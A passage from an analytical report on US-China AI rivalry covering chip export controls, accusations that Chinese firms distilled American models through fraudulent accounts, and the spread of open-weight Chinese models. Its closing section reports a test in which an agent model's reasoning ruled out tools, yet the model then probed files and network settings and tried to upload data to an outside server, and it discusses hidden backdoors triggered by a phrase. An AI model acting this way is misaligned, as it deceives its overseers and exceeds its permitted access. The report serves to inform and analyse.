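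A company that paid ten times the normal price for all its chips would get a tenth of the computing power for its money. By the formula above, this would delay the company by about 11 months. The $3.4 million price is the top of the range in one city and doesn't measure how many chips get through, but nobody would pay so much if smuggled chips were plentiful.

Enforcement also seems to have become stricter in late 2026. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told partners in South-East Asia of a temporary halt in shipments. Malaysia has told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the new American rule. A supplier that fears losing its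 licences may do more to enforce the controls than American inspectors can.

### What the time is worth

People who want to sell more chips to China argue that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. If Chinese developers build everything on Nvidia's chips and software, they will need Nvidia for the next generation too, and Washington will be able to cut off supply in a real crisis, whereas controls use up that leverage now.

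But a chip keeps working after its seller stops supplying new ones, and Liang expects to use Nvidia chips for about five years. Sales would therefore give China computing power immediately, and the United States could only refuse to supply replacements later. The Chinese government also understands the argument for making China dependent on American chips, which may be one reason it objected to the H200. That dependence is difficult to create while the government discourages people from buying the chips.

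The other argument for selling is that the revenue would pay for American research. Castellano cites a Reuters report that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia graphics cards, worth nearly $70 billion at list prices. These were not orders. Their average list price would be below $12,000, so most of the cards cannot have been Nvidia's best AI chips.

Nvidia loses much less than $70 billion if it can sell its chips to someone else, and at the moment it usually can. Stan cites a Taiwanese report that new orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. While chips are this scarce, selling one to a Chinese company often makes an American company wait longer. This argument would fail if supply caught up with demand, and it is weaker for older chips that American companies no longer want.

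The value of a few months' delay depends on what happens in those months. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that fears about selling chips to China rest on the idea that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is close. If it is not, strict controls may cost American companies the world's largest chip market for little in return.

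In February 2026 Brookings supported this with evidence that AI progress had plateaued, but a plateau is no longer believable given the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November. Fast progress does not prove that superintelligence is near, so the conditional argument still holds, but it now favours the controls more than it did in February. If AI begins to greatly speed up AI research, a three-month lead could become much larger. If it does not, China will reach the same abilities three months later, and the controls will have given the United States a temporary advantage at a lasting commercial cost.

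The Internet Governance Project draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to argue that countries gain more from using a technology throughout their economy than from developing it first. Export controls can slow adoption inside China, because running models also takes chips. They do much less to slow it abroad, because they cannot stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes.

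Withholding chips hurts other countries as well as America and China. Chinese companies dominate South-East Asia's market for rented computing power, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), so the November rule takes away many data centres' main customers. Ronit Jain, whose start-up Liquid Compute is building an exchange for computing power, told Bloomberg that data centres in the region were trying to sell their spare capacity to American buyers (*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, The Business Times, 2026). If they succeed, the rule will widen the gap in computing power by adding to America's supply as well as cutting China's, but partly at the expense of countries whose cooperation Washington needs.

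Retaliation is the hardest drawback of chip controls to estimate, because Beijing uses its rare-earth controls in disputes over tariffs as well as chips. The US Trade Representative said that chip controls were not a major topic when Presidents Trump and Xi met in spring 2026. China either does not expect to negotiate their removal or has decided that it would rather have its own chips.

### The missing comparison

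When the United States imposed the first chip controls in 2022, some experts thought American AI was at least three years ahead of China's (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The lead is now a matter of months. Critics conclude the controls failed, while defenders say China would have caught up completely without them.

The effect of the controls is China's lag with them minus the lag it would have had without them, and nobody can observe the second number. Suppose the lag is six months today. If it would have been two months without the controls, they added four. If it would have been six anyway, they had no effect. If Chinese companies would have been less efficient without the controls and eight months behind, the controls shortened the lag by two months.

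Researchers often estimate a policy's effect by using a comparison group. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* counted forks, the copies programmers make of a software project in order to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by an average of 0.143 for each Chinese language-model project and 0.012 for each American one. If American developers show what Chinese developers would have done without the restrictions, the effect was the difference, 0.131 weekly forks per project.

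That assumption is questionable, because a popular Chinese model released in the same weeks could also have led to more forks in China, so the researchers claim only an association. Forks also measure interest in software, not the strength of models. Frontier models have no good comparison group, because no third country has an AI industry like China's.

The November 2026 rule may allow a better comparison, because it should affect some Chinese companies more than others. Moonshot depends on computing power abroad, whereas Liang said that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters. If Moonshot slows down and DeepSeek does not, the rule is a likely cause.

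American companies began to block distillation more effectively at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two changes as a joint threat. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on those defences and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. A late release would therefore be poor evidence of the chip rule's own effect.

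### What would count as evidence

Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China’s AI*, proposes judging the controls by China's chipmaking, the quality of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. More specific measurements could help to show whether the November rule is working:

| Measurement | Evidence for the controls | Evidence against them |
|---|---|---|
| Time between new pre-trained models at Moonshot | Grows towards a year | Stays near six months |
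| Largest Chinese training run | Falls further behind the largest American one | Keeps pace with it |
| Rent for Nvidia chips in South-East Asia | Falls compared with rent elsewhere | Moves with rent elsewhere |
| Grey-market price of Nvidia servers in China | Stays far above the normal price | Falls towards the normal price |
| Training of DeepSeek V5 | Late, or back on Nvidia chips | On time, on Huawei chips |

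Release dates can mislead, because a company short of chips can keep releasing improved versions of an old model. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was also an upgrade of an existing model. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule it would release its next major model around January 2027.

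The first price figures are ambiguous. Liquid Compute's index shows that the price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. But Jain said prices had already begun to fall in October, before the rule took effect, and the November price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. The index also tracks more than 200 companies, so on its own it cannot separate South-East Asia from the rest of the market. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database of chip imports, based partly on customs records, which could show whether chips are going elsewhere.

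Chinese models released in early 2027 will be weak evidence of the rule's effect, because companies will have trained them largely on computing power they had before November. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers also have until 17 February to obtain licences. Any large effect on training should begin to show in models released in mid-2027.

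## Training on a rival's answers, and the accusations against Chinese companies

Chip controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but not what they can learn from American models available over the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government say that Chinese companies have collected those models' answers on an enormous scale for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese government calls the accusations groundless. Only the American companies can see most of the evidence, and people disagree about which kinds of distillation are wrong.

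### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original technique in 2015. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The developer shows the teacher and the student the same text and adjusts the student to minimise

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to token i and qᵢ is the student's. L is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

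Suppose a text begins "The doctor told her to", and the teacher gives "rest" a probability of 70%, "stop" 20% and "eat" 10%. A student trained on these probabilities learns all three at once. A customer of a paid service usually gets only the finished text. If the teacher writes "rest", the formula reduces to −log q for that one word, and the student learns nothing directly about the alternatives. Over many repeated requests, the words would appear in the teacher's proportions, so training on text alone also moves the student toward the teacher's probabilities, but much more slowly. Estimating the 20% probability to within about two percentage points would take roughly 400 answers.

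Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that this makes the technical form impossible with closed models. He prefers to call today's practice synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training. The term is broader because it includes text that a company generates with its own models. When DeepSeek merges its own specialist models into one, it can use their full probabilities because it has their weights, but it cannot do that with Claude or GPT.

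A developer can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or mark the student's attempts. When the teacher marks attempts, the student learns from the marks instead of copying the teacher's wording.

### What a student can and cannot gain

Lambert expects the largest gains where a company has no training process of its own for a skill. For example, a company that has never trained an agent could quickly improve its model by training it on thousands of sessions in which Claude uses tools. Good alternative data may be hard to buy. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, reports that one Chinese team tried data from Chinese vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the time.

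But the student does not get the teacher's weights, design or training code, and it gets no good answers to questions that the teacher refuses. Lambert says researchers have often seen a particular teacher's answers make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The best models now also depend on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers cannot replace them.

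A model distilled from another can still overtake it, so a Chinese company that relies on distillation does not have to stay behind. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well.

### What American law forbids

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and can run it without the owner. Distilling a model, which doesn't involve breaking into the owner's computers, produces a different model that behaves similarly in the areas the distilling company asked about. American officials often call distillation theft too, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that this label fits American law badly.

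Distillation does not copy a model's software, which copyright can protect. The model's answers usually have no human author, so nobody owns the copyright in them. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a website, but that case also involved a private database and allegedly copied code.

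Distillation often breaches a contract, because the terms of service for the main American models forbid customers from using them to build competing ones. Lambert says that companies have taken no action against smaller developers who ignored this. Fraudulent access is legally more serious. Under *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a customer who may lawfully use a computer system does not generally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just by using it for an improper purpose. Sokhansanj thinks the Act could apply to a company that returned under a false identity after the provider had cut it off, in which case the offence would be the access itself, regardless of how the company used the answers.

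Several common practices show how much depends on permission:

- **A company's own models.** American laboratories routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and nobody objects.
- **American companies and Chinese models.** Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This is distillation in the same sense as Moonshot's alleged use of Claude, but Moonshot had published the model for others to use. Anyone who runs a published model can also read its full probabilities. Cursor's Composer 2 is a different case, because Cursor started from Kimi's actual weights.
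- **American companies and each other's models.** Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. He added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".
- **Text from the web.** Web pages now contain a great many AI answers, so a company that trains on them learns from ChatGPT and Claude without using either service or agreeing to its terms.

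A Chinese model that writes like Claude, or even calls itself Claude, may have learned to do so from Claude's outputs on the web, so this behavior is weak evidence that its developer deliberately distilled Claude.

### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation after the release of R1. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

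The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said that Moonshot and MiniMax had focused on coding and tool use, while DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers and to write politically acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

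Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, according to a report on Euronext's website. If Anthropic is right, the operators had more exchanges with Claude in those six weeks than Anthropic attributed to the other three companies combined.

The US government made its own accusations. In an April memorandum, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a diplomatic cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

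The most detailed government document is an advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also named Alibaba, Z.ai and StepFun, and described distillation as the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models. The agencies alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. They said that Moonshot had used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

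The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data, but they did not estimate that cost. According to SecureWorld, the agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1 and listed GPT-5 among its targets. OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used GPT-5's answers only in later models.

### The replies, and what outsiders can check

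The companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had replied when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not immediately respond in June. The Chinese government has answered on their behalf. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and promised countermeasures if Washington acted, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In a note on the July statement, an American translator points out that the ministry both denied the practice and defended it as normal.

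The most specific reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes him as saying that Anthropic released Fable on 1 July and Moonshot released K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and 1 July was when access abroad resumed after the American export order. Moonshot could therefore have had about five weeks, minus the time the model was switched off.

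That is too short to pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, but long enough to add Fable's answers during post-training. If Moonshot had collected 85 billion tokens, training K3 on them would have taken about 5 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb, or about 18 hours on 2,000 H200s. Xia's argument shows that Moonshot did not build K3 mainly from Fable, but it does not rule out that Moonshot made some use of Fable.

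An accuser can show that distillation mattered only by establishing that a company collected a rival's answers, trained on them, and got a better model as a result. Anthropic's evidence mostly concerns collection. It says it identified the companies with "high confidence" from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that partner companies confirmed some of the findings. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, has not published the records. Still, such specific claims would be risky to invent, and OpenAI made similar ones.

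Researchers interviewed about Kimi K3 for Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to the lack of evidence. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who had strong reason to agree with the White House, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The claim of state involvement is weaker still. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the government had directed them.

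The best independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports its main finding that Chinese organisations are using increasingly sophisticated methods to train their own models on the output of leading American ones. The practice is therefore unlikely to be rare in China. How much each of the six companies did this, and how much it gained, is much less certain.

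### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Lambert assumes that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table multiplies Anthropic's exchange counts by that range and compares the totals with the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens | Share of 33 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | about 0.01% |
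| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 0.1–0.3% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 0.4–1% |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion | 0.9–2.2% |

These amounts are tiny for pre-training but large for post-training. The developers of Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers, less than the low estimate for Moonshot. The true totals could be higher, since Anthropic can count only the exchanges with Claude that it noticed. The estimates could also overstate the effect, because a company may discard most of what it collects.

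DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the view that distillation explains most of China's progress. It makes some of the best Chinese models, yet Anthropic attributed fewer than 1% of the February exchanges to it, and Lambert expected those few exchanges to have a negligible effect on V4. The September advisory describes a much longer DeepSeek campaign against several companies' models, but SecureWorld's account gives no total for it.

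Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor even in post-training. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is some evidence against him, because one of The Business Times' unnamed sources blamed it partly on American defences against distillation, and these would delay only a developer that relied on it. But this is one person's account, and Z.ai says that the smaller GLM-5.4, released instead, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Distillation probably saves Chinese companies significant time on particular skills, such as coding and tool use. It cannot replace pre-training, and they also save time through efficient design and published methods.

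If The Decoder is right that Anthropic's filters explain Kimi K3's weak hacking scores, those scores are a rare sign of distillation in a finished model. The scores fit that explanation, because Claude's answers would have included plenty of good code but very few working exploits for the model to train on.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. K3 would also have done badly if Moonshot had not trained it much on hacking. Chinese models have also trailed far behind on abstract reasoning and rewriting programs, which Anthropic has no reason to filter. CAISI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than overall, whereas the filters should make a heavily distilled model lag more. Three months after K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated attacks, so Moonshot evidently found some way to teach hacking, most likely reinforcement learning on tasks that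 a computer can check. A better test would compare Chinese models on blocked and unblocked topics of equal difficulty.

Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more important, because extracting answers at scale takes advanced chips. The argument is doubtful for simple imitation, which in the Kimi example needs only 2,000 chips for less than a day. It is more convincing for reinforcement learning, where the student model has to generate an enormous number of attempts.

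### The crackdown of 2026

American companies have done more than the government to restrict distillation. Anthropic's first measures, in February, included automatic detection, sharing information with rivals and cloud companies, and stricter checks on accounts for schools, researchers and start-ups. In the autumn it began to protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers can no longer freely rewrite earlier parts of a conversation that contains this reasoning. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the restriction applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts.

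Protections against distillation also inconvenience honest customers. Developers often shorten a long conversation or change an agent's tools halfway through a task. They now have to adapt their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens. Lambert thinks fear of distillation also led Google to hide its Gemini models' reasoning, which academic researchers had been relying on.

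Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports Anthropic's claim that its measures cut the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90–99%. Anthropic also said that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that its detection system had a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even with a rate of 0.1%, about half of the flagged accounts would be innocent if one account in a thousand belonged to a distiller.

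In their September advisory, the three agencies recommended that companies give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, because a warning would help them adapt. This makes mistakes more serious, since customers who are wrongly suspected won't be told. SecureWorld points out that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. The trouble at Z.ai suggests that companies can at least make distillation much harder, though in February Lambert thought it almost impossible to stop while they sold access to their best models.

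The US government has mostly made threats. Export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would allow sanctions, which Sokhansanj calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). But by 15 October the Commerce Department had not added any Chinese developer of open-weight models to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. Zhou reports that David Sacks, a prominent Trump adviser on AI, suggested that the companies' own defences had made government action less urgent.

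Critics of the crackdown often accuse the American companies of a double standard, because these companies trained their own models on other people's writing. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement when it covered the February accusations. This history is a good reason not to give AI companies new property rights in their models' answers, though it does not excuse fraudulent accounts. Sokhansanj fears that such rights would let companies that learned from everyone else's work prevent others from doing the same with theirs. He would rather help companies share information about fraudulent accounts, and give them legal protection from antitrust claims when they do.

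Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3 helped with hacking without objection. However, many safeguards are separate filters that each developer has to build around its own model, so distillation may not be the reason Kimi K3 helped. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI measure how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities before Congress passes stronger laws.

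Two other proposals would restrict the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the Pentagon to use models from ten Chinese developers or "derivative models", including any substantially derived from a restricted model by distillation. An American model trained on enough of Kimi's answers could fall under that ban, even if Moonshot had permitted the training.

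## Freely downloadable Chinese models and their spread

Anybody can download most of the Chinese models that Congress wants to keep out of federal agencies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published the weights of their leading models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best ones closed. Publishing the weights has helped Chinese models spread far beyond China and makes them much harder to restrict than chips.

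### What publication gives away

An open-weight model isn't necessarily open source, because its developer usually withholds the training data and can attach conditions to the weights. Alibaba, for instance, publishes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under its own licence, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). A model can also be cheap without being open. Stan reports that Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Customers depend on Alibaba to keep offering it.

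Open-weight models can be expensive to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. At $2 an hour each, these would cost about $1.1 million a year, enough to buy roughly 250 billion tokens of output from Qwen4-Max. Smaller users therefore tend to pay a cloud company to run the model. If that company raises its prices, they can switch to another and keep the same model.

Competition among suppliers and the publication of models weaken a monopoly in different ways. Suppose a customer can choose among three closed models, and each supplier has a 10% chance of cutting the customer off next year. If the suppliers decide independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that one government will order them all to stop, the risk is at least 10% no matter how many companies compete.

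Someone who already has a copy of a published model runs almost no risk of losing access to it, since nobody can recall the copy. Grogan argues that a government that holds the weights therefore does not depend on a supplier's policies or finances.

However, if Moonshot stopped publishing new models, its users would be left with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would soon be outdated. Governments can also ban the use of a model, though banks and public agencies are more likely to comply than criminals.

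### Why Chinese companies publish, and why some hold back

Publishing an expensive model helps a Chinese company in several ways. A foreign bank that would not send its records to Beijing may run a Chinese model on its own computers. A developer with too few chips to serve everyone can let foreign users run the model on their own chips. Publication also brings attention. Luong writes that popular open models helped Moonshot and MiniMax attract engineers and capital, and that MiniMax's share price doubled on its first day of trading.

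Free models also put pressure on rivals' prices. This especially suits Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and can earn money from running a model it gives away. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on charging for their models.

The Chinese state encourages openness too. By Luong's count, the number of open Chinese models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American number grew from 213 to 622. The Chinese number grew much faster in percentage terms, but from a much smaller base, so its growth is weak evidence that the state's encouragement worked.

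Some of these reasons weaken once a company has plenty of chips and customers. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed three months after publishing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the only Max model it had opened until then, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. So the decision is partly a return to its earlier practice. Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. ByteDance, another large company with its own data centres, also keeps its best model closed.

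Companies may publish their models while they are behind and stop when they have something worth protecting. Qwen4-Max fits this explanation only loosely, since it came first on four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba reported.

### The "two loops" argument

Luong's paper, written in March 2026 for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that openness gives China an advantage that chip controls barely touch. It describes two feedback loops:

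- **Software:** companies publish models, developers around the world adopt and adapt them, and the improvements lead to better models, which attract more developers.
- **Industry:** cheap models let manufacturers put AI into factories and robots, which produce data that nobody can collect from the web. The data lead to better models, which spread further.

Small models connect the two, because checking parts on a production line takes far less computing power than running a frontier model, and a company can adapt a published model for the job in days. American controls mainly restrict the chips used to train frontier models, so they would not affect the industrial loop.

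Publishing models clearly leads to adoption, but it is less clear that adoption helps the developer build better models. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba neither money nor data, whereas the owner of a closed service can learn from how customers use it. Luong gives two examples of other companies improving Qwen models. DeepSeek used R1 to train a stronger version of one, and ByteDance adapted another to describe videos. ByteDance's version was the most downloaded model in late 2025 on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. Alibaba benefits from such work only if the other companies publish what they learned, and then American companies can learn from it too.

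The evidence for the industrial loop is weaker. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong that used cameras and AI to improve its inspections, cutting equipment repair rates by 20% and saving more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. This doesn't show that the factory's data improved a model anyone else uses. A manufacturer has little reason to share its data with competitors, and photographs of one plant's products would do little to improve a general-purpose model. Luong also quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered", and notes that Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data.

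The industrial loop also requires China to use AI more than its rivals do. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though its data for China were weaker. These figures don't measure use in factories, where China may well be ahead. If the loop works, Chinese models for robots and manufacturing should start to outperform foreign ones by a growing margin, which researchers could test directly.

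Luong's argument about the controls is stronger. Small models need so few chips that Chinese factories could still run them during a severe chip shortage.

### How widely people use Chinese models

*占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, more than American models, citing the site's spring 2026 report. Alibaba's Qwen models had 3 billion downloads in six months, while Google's open models had 418 million and Meta's had 227 million, according to *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

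Three billion downloads in six months is more than 16 million a day. Few of these can be people choosing a model, so automated systems must download the same files repeatedly, for instance whenever a company starts a new server. A tiny model that runs on a phone also counts the same as one that fills a rack of chips.

The number of derivatives, models that other people make from a published one, is better evidence that developers work with it. Luong counted over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen at the end of 2025, and Alibaba counted over 300,000 by August 2026. But such counts include compressed copies, which are essentially the same model in a smaller file.

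Paid use is harder to inflate. In the week of 3–9 August 2026, customers of the model marketplace OpenRouter used 34.25 trillion tokens from Chinese models and 9.17 trillion from American ones, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). Chinese models therefore had 79% of the two countries' total, but these figures exclude direct sales and measure tokens rather than revenue. If American tokens cost ten times as much on average, American models would have earned 73% of the revenue. Weekly figures are also volatile, with American use more than doubling in that week alone.

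Chinese companies have had much less success with chatbots for the public. Luong cites a RAND study in which American models received 93% of visits to the websites of leading language models in August 2025. That December, ChatGPT's site had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek's had 451 million.

Western businesses use Chinese models, but nobody has a good count of how many do. Cursor and Harvey have built products on Kimi, and Airbnb uses Qwen to answer customers' questions. Luong also reports an estimate by a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. This is one investor's rough impression and should carry little weight.

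Companies are managing their AI bills in ways that favour cheap models. 龙 cites a June 2026 report by the bank UBS, which found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. Many send only difficult work to the most expensive models and route simple tasks to cheaper ones, some of them Chinese. A Chinese model can therefore process a large share of a company's tokens while the company still relies on Claude or GPT for its hardest problems.

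### Why the price per word misleads

Price lists make some Chinese models look far cheaper than they turn out to be. CAISI's cost comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with the similarly able GPT-5.4 mini used these prices per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Stored input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charges about a fifth as much as OpenAI for stored input (text it has already processed) and 23% less for output, but more than twice as much for new input.

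An agent that reads 50,000 new tokens, rereads a million stored ones and writes 20,000 would cost 17.1 cents to run with DeepSeek and 20.3 cents with OpenAI, making DeepSeek 16% cheaper. But a 2,000-token summary of a new 100,000-token document would cost 18.1 cents with DeepSeek and 8.4 cents with OpenAI.

These calculations assume that both models write equally long answers, which they do not. Prices stayed the same throughout CAISI's tests, so the differences in relative cost, from DeepSeek being 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive, came from the number and kind of tokens each model used. If output tokens had accounted for the whole cost, DeepSeek would have written 39% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 mini on the benchmark where its relative cost was lowest and 82% more where it was highest.

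CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money customers spend on failed attempts. A model that fails more often therefore costs more per useful result. Even so, DeepSeek seems to have become more competitive since September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

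Releasing a model's weights does not necessarily push its price to the lowest level. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, notes that Kimi K3 costs more than other Chinese models, though still much less than its American rivals. One likely reason is that the model is so large that few companies have enough chips to offer it for less.

### Security concerns

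Anyone who uses a Chinese model through a service run from China sends text to a company that the Chinese authorities could order to hand it over. A company that runs the weights on its own computers, or pays an American host to do so, can use the same model without sending its text to China.

An AI agent can run commands, including ones that send files. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a post by the Canadian AI company Cohere, warns that such a model can leak data even when a company hosts it itself. In a routine security test, Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model's written reasoning ruled out using any tools, but it then looked through a folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba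 storage site in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

Espionage is an unlikely explanation. The string was a placeholder that contained nothing worth stealing, and the model wrote a normal rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Researchers whom TechCrunch consulted thought it was probably a quirk of training, and Alibaba may well have trained its agents on tasks involving its own cloud storage. Cohere also sells competing models. But KIberblick counted more than three million downloads of the model, and even an unintentional quirk could send a real file to Beijing.

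The incident also shows how hard hidden behaviour is to find. Cohere saw it in fewer than one call in 100,000. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 10,000 calls, and would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance. A deliberate backdoor could be even harder to find, because its maker could train the model to misbehave only after a particular phrase. Blocking an agent's outside connections prevents uploads, but it does not stop the model from putting flaws into the code it writes.

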